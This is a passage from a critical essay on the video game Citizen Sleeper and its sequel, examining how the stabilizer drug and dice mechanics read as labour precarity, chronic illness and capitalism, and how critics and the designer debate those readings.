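Damian Martin also offers a more personal explanation for the failing frame. They told Vice that turning debt into something about a body seemed a "natural leap" at the time. They connected it only in retrospect with their own depression, depersonalisation (a sense of being detached from oneself) and gender dysphoria (the distress of a body that doesn't match one's gender).

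They were surer of this by the time they were finishing the sequel. They told Kunzelman, in Paste's *Bodies and Long-Term Harm*, that writing about a robot had always seemed strange because they don't care much about AI. They had needed "an alienated subject with an alienated body", and making the character a robot gave them permission to write about the small private pains that people never mention.

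The dice fit this account as well as they fit gig work. In a talk that GamesHub quotes, Damian Martin compared the morning roll to waking up with clinical depression and not knowing what state they would be in. Some days bring a handful of 1s, and others bring five 6s, more energy than they know what to do with. Wildgoose wasn't sure that the rules simulate depression, but thought they truthfully captured how anyone can feel better equipped to face some days than others.

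Damian Martin told Couture that anyone who has had to take medicine on a schedule for a long time will recognise the rhythm of the stabilizer. Players with chronic illnesses did recognise it. *Citizen Sleeper: Chronic Illness as Game of Chance*, an essay on the website Language at Play, compares the game's dice to spoon theory, which many chronically ill people use to explain their lives to others. In that theory, a person wakes up with a limited number of spoons, and everything they do uses up at least one, however easy it looks.

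The essay has good reason to prefer dice to spoons. Spoons are all alike, so they show only how much a person can do in a day, while dice also show how well it is likely to go. Someone may have the strength for one demanding task on a good morning and for none on a bad one, even with the same number of things to do.

The match is less good for treatment. A single injection returns the Sleeper to full condition, and few chronic illnesses respond that well to treatment. The essay mentions ME/CFS, in which even slight exertion can cause a crash that lasts for days or does permanent harm, and describes the sequel's stress-damaged dice as closer to that. The first game better resembles life on a maintenance drug that works well as long as the patient can get it.

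### Whether the two readings compete

Reading the frame mainly as an image of illness makes Essen-Arp seem incidental, since no one deliberately causes most illnesses. But calling the decay an illness could excuse the company if the decay is mainly a way to control its workers.

Accounts differ on why the frame fails. TV Tropes describes the need for stabilizer as a failsafe in case a Sleeper goes rogue. Price, in Vice, also calls the decay planned, but she explains that a human mind naturally rejects an unfamiliar synthetic body, as a patient may reject a transplanted organ, and that stabilizer reminds the mind of its connection to the body. In her version, Essen-Arp could have trapped its workers without inventing the illness, by leaving them with a condition that only its own product treats.

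This is why the readings mostly support each other. The Sleeper's illness would be a nuisance if stabilizer were free, and Dragos's wages would be merely low if the Sleeper had a healthy frame. The danger comes from having to earn the price of a treatment with the body that needs it. *Becoming the Sleeper*, a newsletter essay by a player who spent a week in hospital, describes the same trap outside the game: the player lay on a drip of life-saving medication while trying to find the strength to send the emails and forms that would protect a job. Damian Martin told Bea that immigrants and disabled players also saw themselves in the game because "we're all in the soup together".

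The readings disagree about the remedy. On the labour reading, a free and reliable supply of stabilizer would solve most of the problem. On readings through chronic illness or dysphoria, the free drug would help, but the Sleeper would still have to take it on schedule, in a body that may not feel like theirs. Price writes that after an injection the Sleeper's body feels like their own again. A fairer economy would make the injection affordable, but the Sleeper would still need it to feel that way.

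### What happens at zero

All of this depends on the player being afraid of running out of condition. When condition reaches zero, the Sleeper loses a point from one of its main skills and carries on. But an early tutorial warns of a "breakdown" at zero without explaining what that is, so most players will assume it means death and the end of the game.

A breakdown lowers a skill, so every die spent on that kind of work counts for one less. Players earn skill points by finishing drives, so a breakdown can cancel the reward for a whole quest, though it doesn't send them back to the beginning.

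Players also can't easily undo a mistake, because the game saves itself about once a minute. This prevents what players call save scumming, reloading an earlier save until a choice or a roll turns out well. Damian Martin told Vice that they saw themself as a tabletop game master, who has to make failures interesting and never "shut the book" on a player. A bad shift should become part of the Sleeper's story, which can't happen if the player can erase it.

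They deliberately left the breakdown undefined. They wanted the "fear and tension of the bar going down", but they also wanted as many people as possible to experience scraping by and building on their failures. A real game over would have shut some players out, and a full explanation would have removed the fear. So they balanced the game hoping that most players would never reach zero, and let those players keep believing that something terrible would happen if they did.

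It worked on Klepek, who looked up a walkthrough, found the section on what happens at zero and stopped himself from opening it. It may have worked too well on others. A TV Tropes contributor advises anyone who is close to a breakdown and can't afford stabilizer to start the game over, which is what Damian Martin designed the breakdown to prevent.

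## Whether the game criticises its economy or rewards fitting into it

Players seldom fear a breakdown for the whole game, because most Sleepers eventually stop being poor. Wesley LeBlanc, who reviewed *Citizen Sleeper* for Game Informer, did very badly early on and lost the use of one of the Sleeper's abilities, but had stopped thinking about money by the end. This can weaken the game's extensive criticism of its economy. If a runaway with no rights, no money and a failing body can work its way to comfort in a few dozen days, a player might conclude that the system isn't so bad.

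### How the Sleeper stops being poor

Later in the game, safe, repeatable jobs pay well. Contributors to TV Tropes say it isn't unusual to finish with more than 1,000 cryo, by which time only food is worth buying. That sum would once have paid for ten doses from Sabine, but a player who follows her story to the end loses her as a supplier. She and Rabiah, a Yatagan enforcer, get the Sleeper a job guarding Yannick, the gang's leader, and the Sleeper destroys the transmitter that controls his body. Sabine hands over several free vials and warns that there will be no more, since Yannick was the source.

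The Sleeper can grow mushrooms for a replacement stabilizer, according to an achievement guide titled *Citizen Sleeper*. The Sleeper pays 60 cryo to enter the Lowend and another 150 to cross to the Greenway, where it joins a farming community called the Hypha Commune and meets Riko, a botanist. Riko first asks for three spores, then for enough mushrooms to fill a twelve-segment clock, with a girolle filling two segments and a matsutake three. Finally, she asks for three clubheads, a rarer mushroom, and uses them to make a dose of stabilizer. She will make more whenever the Sleeper brings her more clubheads.

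Oddly, according to TV Tropes, clubheads don't grow while the Sleeper is carrying any stabilizer, so the Sleeper can't stockpile it. This makes it hard to become a dealer, though Damian Martin may only have wanted to keep a little pressure on the player.

Steven Scaife, in Slant Magazine, thinks the player's comfort damages the game. In some storylines the player ends up just waiting, and a station that first seemed large and indifferent starts to look like a "clockwork diorama" built around the player. Scaife's complaint is about drama, but it also has a political side, because a player who no longer suffers under the Eye's economy has less reason to object to it.

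David Wildgoose became comfortable too, as he describes in GamesHub. A contract with Bliss, an engineer on the station, was due that day, and his only remaining dice were a 2 and a 1. He used an upgrade point to unlock a once-a-day reroll and got two 6s. He fitted out a home with the pay and had enough left to feed a stray cat, but he felt he had been lucky and was still at the mercy of a bigger system. That conclusion is reasonable, but players have to reach it themselves, because the Sleeper keeps the home whether or not they do.

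### Survival through mutual aid

Damian Martin's account of the game starts from the same feeling of smallness. In a talk that GamesHub quotes, they said precarity means struggling against systems bigger than you, so you have to build "your own allyships, your own mutual aid, your own structures". Mutual aid is help that people in need give one another directly, without waiting for an employer, a charity or the state.

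In the thesis, Chase argues that Tsing's mushroom pickers show how precarity, which most people see only as something to avoid, may lead to "salvation in community and mutual aid", and that the game lets players experience this for themselves. Chase contrasts the dice, which express precarity, with the networks found throughout the game, from the fungi to cyberspace to the commune. Chase sees in these networks a picture of life after neoliberalism, the market-first politics of recent decades.

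The rules offer some good evidence for this. Damian Martin told Xbox Wire's *Episode 3* (2023) that the decisions that affect their own life are seldom about what they say and usually about "what I turn up to do, the people that I help". The game works the same way, because friendship uses up dice that could have earned money. In return, most of what keeps the Sleeper alive, including its first bed, first meal and home-grown medicine, comes from somebody who took an interest in it. Late in the game, once money stopped mattering, LeBlanc likewise spent the dice on characters who had become friends and, in some cases, family.

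LeBlanc's experience is also a problem for the reading, because mutual aid is supposed to make poor people safer while they are still poor, and LeBlanc became generous only after becoming safe. Danielle Partis, quoted in Microsoft's *Citizen Sleeper 2* (2025), remembers the first game as an isolated journey where helping yourself was often "a zero-sum game". Scaife adds that the workers make the Sleeper a pivotal figure on the Eye, which is a strange position for one member of a network of equals.

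### Horatio Alger in space

The best case against the game comes from a review by TeN on Backloggd, a website where players log and rate games. TeN cried at the story and recommends the game without reservation, but also calls it one of the "most effective pieces of capitalist propaganda" they have encountered.

TeN's Sleeper began as an escaped slave and worked gig by gig until it was the sole owner of a bar and restaurant, with five homes and several ways to treat its body. TeN compares this to the novels of Horatio Alger, the nineteenth-century American writer whose poor boys rise to respectability. TeN also borrows the phrase "entrepreneurship of the self", which means treating your own life as a business to invest in, from the game theorist Patrick Jagoda, who applies it to the farming game *Stardew Valley*. A Sleeper does this when it turns finished quests into skill points, better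 results and more income, however the dialogue portrays corporations.

Wildgoose's point about the two 6s doesn't really answer this. Alger's heroes also need luck, typically a chance meeting with a rich man who takes a liking to them, and readers still admire their hard work.

TeN's main exhibit is the commune. The Sleeper puts in volunteer hours on the farm or in the canteen until the members let it join, and an achievement called "COMMUNIST" pops up. The text says that members work regular shifts in exchange for meals. In practice, TeN found, a shift played much like any other gig, and nothing happened to a member who never turned up. (A commune that feeds absentees is either very generous or not much of a simulation.)

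Another player replied that the shifts do differ, because once the Sleeper is a member, its work assignment has the same result whatever the die shows. A 1 can injure the Sleeper on the freighter, but in the commune it earns the same meal as a 6, which is a neat way to express "from each according to their ability" in dice.

TeN accepted the correction but replied that this work becomes available too late. By the time the Sleeper can join, it has plenty of cryo and never enough dice, so it makes more sense to buy a meal than to work for one. This seems right, and the tolls add to the problem. A starving Sleeper would benefit most from the one workplace on the Eye where a bad roll carries no penalty, but it must pay 210 cryo in tolls to get there.

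TeN is less convincing in calling membership in the commune an afterthought that opens nothing new. Joining leads to Riko's experiments, which produce the home-grown drug, and Gamepur's *All endings in Citizen Sleeper, and how to get them* lists her storyline among the steps to the Gardener's offer. TheGamer's reviewer, who would rather stay on the Eye than take any of the exits, calls the commune "the true escape from the burden of capitalism" because its members' work supplies their own food and medicine. While TeN judges the commune by how a shift there feels, this reviewer looks at what it makes unnecessary. The commune does well by that standard, since it frees the Sleeper from Essen-Arp's drug, which no amount of money from the shipyard can do.

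It is still tied to the market, however. Bliss starts a repair business with seed money from the Sleeper, and one of her first clients is the commune, which tells her only after the job is done that it doesn't use money. It pays her in mushrooms, which she sells for very little. The joke makes fun of the communists, and the player sees it from the point of view of Bliss, whose small business the Sleeper has invested in.

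### A closed future

Cameron Kunzelman, in The A.V. Club, worries that the game has given up on any alternative to capitalism, though he doesn't think it flatters capitalism. He groups it with the story-driven games *Disco Elysium* and *Norco* as "melancholy realism". Their characters' hopes stay tied to their material conditions, and no grand gesture frees them from those conditions. Kunzelman connects this mood with Mark Fisher's book *Capitalist Realism* (2009), which argues that capitalism closes off the future by making itself seem natural. People in such a world have only their friends and community left. Kunzelman says the three games add something vast and inhuman that will continue after everyone is dead. On the Eye, this is the network and the old machinery beneath it. They can stun the Sleeper, who will never understand them or find fulfilment in them.

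His own playthrough ended aboard the *Sidereal Horizon*, where the Sleeper's body shut down function by function after its friends had died of old age. He writes, "The future is closed. Credits roll." He calls the game a treasure but isn't sure he wants to feel this way many more times.

Two things in the game count against Kunzelman's reading. The Gardener offers the Sleeper a place inside the inhuman mind that he treats as out of reach. And if Lem and Mina are both aboard the ship, Lem dies on the voyage but Mina lives to see the planet. Kunzelman does mention that people will have lives there after the Sleeper. Any story that follows its hero until death closes the future in this sense, under capitalism or not. His point about the companies is stronger, because Essen-Arp doesn't stop making Sleepers in any of the first game's endings.

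LeBlanc noticed much the same thing and found it inspiring. The Game Informer review calls capitalism the story's "true antagonist" but describes the game as less a critique of it than a chance to show people persevering and succeeding in spite of it. Ray, by contrast, calls the game "an overt critique of capitalism". They are mostly looking at different parts of the game. The critique is strongest in the situation the Sleeper wakes up in, and the perseverance is in what the Sleeper does next.

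### What hard work gets Lem

Lem's story is the best test of the rags-to-riches reading, because he does everything one of Alger's boys would do. He has heard that workers who help build the *Sidereal Horizon* can earn passage on it, so he works the shifts. When the ship is ready, it turns out that only official employees of its corporate sponsor were ever eligible, and Havenage, the union, has kept that status for its own senior members. The drawing for places was never random, and Lem and Mina don't get places on the ship.

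Castor, a local data broker, offers a way round this. If the Sleeper breaks into a server for identity records, he will turn them into forged tickets, on condition that the Sleeper travels too and spies on the company's business aboard. Four endings follow:

- The Sleeper leaves with Lem and Mina.
- It gives them the tickets and stays behind, which disappoints Castor, though he does nothing about it.
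- It hides the IDs from Lem and throws them away, so that all three remain on the Eye.
- It leaves alone. Gamepur calls this the meanest variation, and gets it by never visiting Lem and Mina's home at all.

Lem's work doesn't get him off the station in any of the endings. He gets out through a forgery and the help of a friend who spent dice on his daughter, which fits Chase's account of the game but not TeN's. But the forgery helps only two people. Everyone else who built the ship on the same promise is still cheated, and the Sleeper never gets to organise them or challenge the union's rule. The third ending is the strangest. In it, the Sleeper keeps its friends close by secretly taking away what they most wanted.

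Feng's story goes further. Hardin, the union leader, used to be at Solheim, where he ruined the lives of Feng's parents and many other workers. Feng confronts him, fails to expose him and has to go into hiding. The Sleeper then steals data from Hardin's agents and learns that he is negotiating with another corporation, Conway. Feng and the Sleeper break into Hardin's security system, watch him offer to let Conway scrap the station, and broadcast the meeting across the Eye.

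This saves thousands of people from eviction or worse, which is much more than perseverance. It also serves the Sleeper's private interest, because Feng disables the tracker in return. Afterwards Havenage gives Feng his job back but shows no sign of changing how it chooses its leaders or shares out tickets, so players who wanted an attack on the system only see one bad man removed. Scaife finds it too tidy that the villains turn out to have corporate ties. This is also a little misleading, since the union cheated Lem without orders from Conway.

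### The refugees

Damian Martin added three free episodes between July 2022 and March 2023, in which others need help more than the Sleeper does. Thousands of refugees arrive in a flotilla, and the authorities hold them in quarantine outside the station, where they begin to starve. In the first episode, *Flux*, the refugees Eshe and Peake slip aboard to find supplies, and the Sleeper has twelve cycles to help them.

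Wealth doesn't make the Flux episode easy. The reviewer in TheGamer's *Citizen Sleeper Episode Flux Review* had a large stockpile from the main game, bribed guards and stole algae, but finished with only two cycles to spare. The reviewer in Inverse's *Citizen Sleeper Episode Flux Review* (2022) failed with a fully upgraded Sleeper after one bad roll shut off a task for three days. This reviewer had also hesitated when an official who seemed kind begged the Sleeper not to break the blockade, because doing so might turn frightened residents against the refugees. The reviewer reflected that the official's system had never helped the Sleeper, but other struggling people had.

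Nicole Clark wrote in her Polygon review of *Flux* that it changed how she played, because she began to build systems to help the wider community and not just her Sleeper's friends. The main game mostly lacks this shift. The second episode, *Refuge*, is slower and focuses on who the refugees are. In *World-Building TTRPG Style with Citizen Sleeper’s Refuge Update*, Damian Martin (2022) explains that the player boards the flotilla and learns about the wider star system from three refugees: Sol, a reluctant leader; Petr, an engineer; and the mysterious Aki. They come from moons with a history of political tension between them, so part of the Sleeper's task is to understand people who don't all agree about what they need.

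In *Purge*, the last episode, everyone on the Eye is in danger. The corporation SenetStat has released a virus, also known as the Flux, to wipe out the system's computers before moving in, and some residents blame the refugees for bringing it. The Sleeper has another twelve cycles, this time to prepare an evacuation and spread the Gardener's influence through the station. TheSixthAxis's *Citizen Sleeper Episode Purge Review* describes the episode as a test of the resources and upgrades the player has built up, and warns that starting it early makes it harder.

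The episodes turn private security towards collective work, but they also depend on it. The Sleeper who can best help the refugees is the one who has already climbed the ladder TeN describes, and TeN could fairly call that help philanthropy. But *Purge* shows how little the ladder is worth when a company can wreck a whole star system to make room for itself. In Inverse's *2022’s Most Slept-On Indie Gets a Dazzling Finale in Citizen Sleeper*, the reviewer meets Tala, the bartender, as she boards a ship to look for her brother, and she offers the reviewer the keys to her bar. The reviewer, who had helped her build a distillery there, doesn't take them and leaves with the flotilla, having decided that home was the people rather than the Eye.

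### The sequel takes the comfort away

*Citizen Sleeper 2: Starward Vector* (2025) follows a new Sleeper whom a gang boss called Laine keeps at work by controlling its supply of stabilizer. The Sleeper tries to end its dependence on the drug by rebooting its system. Something interrupts the reboot, and it wakes with no memory and a malfunctioning body, then flees across an asteroid belt with a friend, Serafin, whom it no longer recognises. In the first game the drug was an expense that a player could come to manage. The sequel begins with a boss using it to control the Sleeper, which is closer to the debt bondage that Damian Martin first had in mind.

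The sequel replaces the drug and the condition meter with stress, which rises when the Sleeper fails an action or ends a cycle hungry. As stress rises, more of the numbers a die can roll will damage it. After three hits the die breaks, and the Sleeper has one fewer action each cycle until it can pay for a repair. A Sleeper with full stress may also get a glitch die, which fails 80% of the time and gives the best possible result the other 20%. A 1 in the first game failed only half the time but could never bring real success, so the glitch die better suits someone desperate enough to gamble.

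Damian Martin meant at least part of this as an answer to the first game. According to Kowatek's *Citizen Sleeper 2 asks how we stay human in a hopeless future*, Damian Martin deliberately made stabilizer easier to afford because they feared that players wouldn't give a harsher game the time. "I needed to win people over," they said. In another interview, *Inside Citizen Sleeper 2 Starward Vector*, they admit that the old design "became predictable", which is why they removed condition and stabilizer.

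Damian Martin had other reasons too. They told TheGamer, in *Crisis and confidence*, that they wanted to prove wrong the people who said the first game wasn't a role-playing game, and told Destructoid that stress suited a story about crisis and things falling apart. The failed reboot comes from their own life. Dominguez (2024) reports in *Stress will tear you apart in Citizen Sleeper 2* that they had an operation twice because the first attempt didn't work.

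The remark about winning people over complicates both sides of the argument about the first game. TeN took the rise to comfort as a lesson in capitalism, and an admirer might take it as the reward for making friends, but Damian Martin describes it as a way to keep people playing. TeN can reply that rewards teach players something whatever the designer intended. Even so, a designer easing the difficulty for a nervous audience is a more believable explanation than TeN's larger fear that the genre is bound to promote self-enrichment.

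The sequel is still partly about small business. The Sleeper now starts with a ship and lives by taking contracts, so it is an owner from the first day, though a very poor one. But it needs a crew, and Damian Martin told Dominguez that they wanted its members to "really push back". For example, the ship stays in port if Serafin doesn't want to leave.

Damian Martin told NPR in January 2025 that the sequel is "very much about bodily autonomy", both literally and politically (WBHM, *This indie sci-fi game is a lesson in resilience and resistance*). They said the series has always been caught between two thoughts: that it may be the most depressing thing in the world that vast systems can crush people without noticing, and that it may be incredible that people build meaningful relationships inside them anyway. Kunzelman's and Chase's readings each fit one of these thoughts. Damian Martin also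 said that games tend to make everything feel permanent, and that this time they wanted players to care about communities they may not be able to stay in, which makes it harder to end up with five homes.

Some critics thought the correction went too far. PopMatters' *Scarity Is Stressed in Video Game ‘Citizen Sleeper II’* describes the game as the most punishing its reviewer had ever played. After one disastrous mission, the reviewer's Sleeper was so stressed that it could do little but pass cycles while Laine closed in. Rollin Bishop of GamesRadar complained instead that the game decided many outcomes in advance and left players little chance to improvise.

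The PopMatters review still admired the sequel's politics. It argues that most popular stories let individuals triumph over adversity without challenging the structures behind it, while the sequel looks to solidarity. Serafin talks of getting inside the system to "organize, undermine". But organising takes spare time and energy, and a Sleeper with five broken dice has neither. The first game gave players enough slack to help other people, which risked making the economy look kind. The sequel makes the economy look as cruel as its characters say it is, but at its harshest it leaves players too worn out to challenge that economy.
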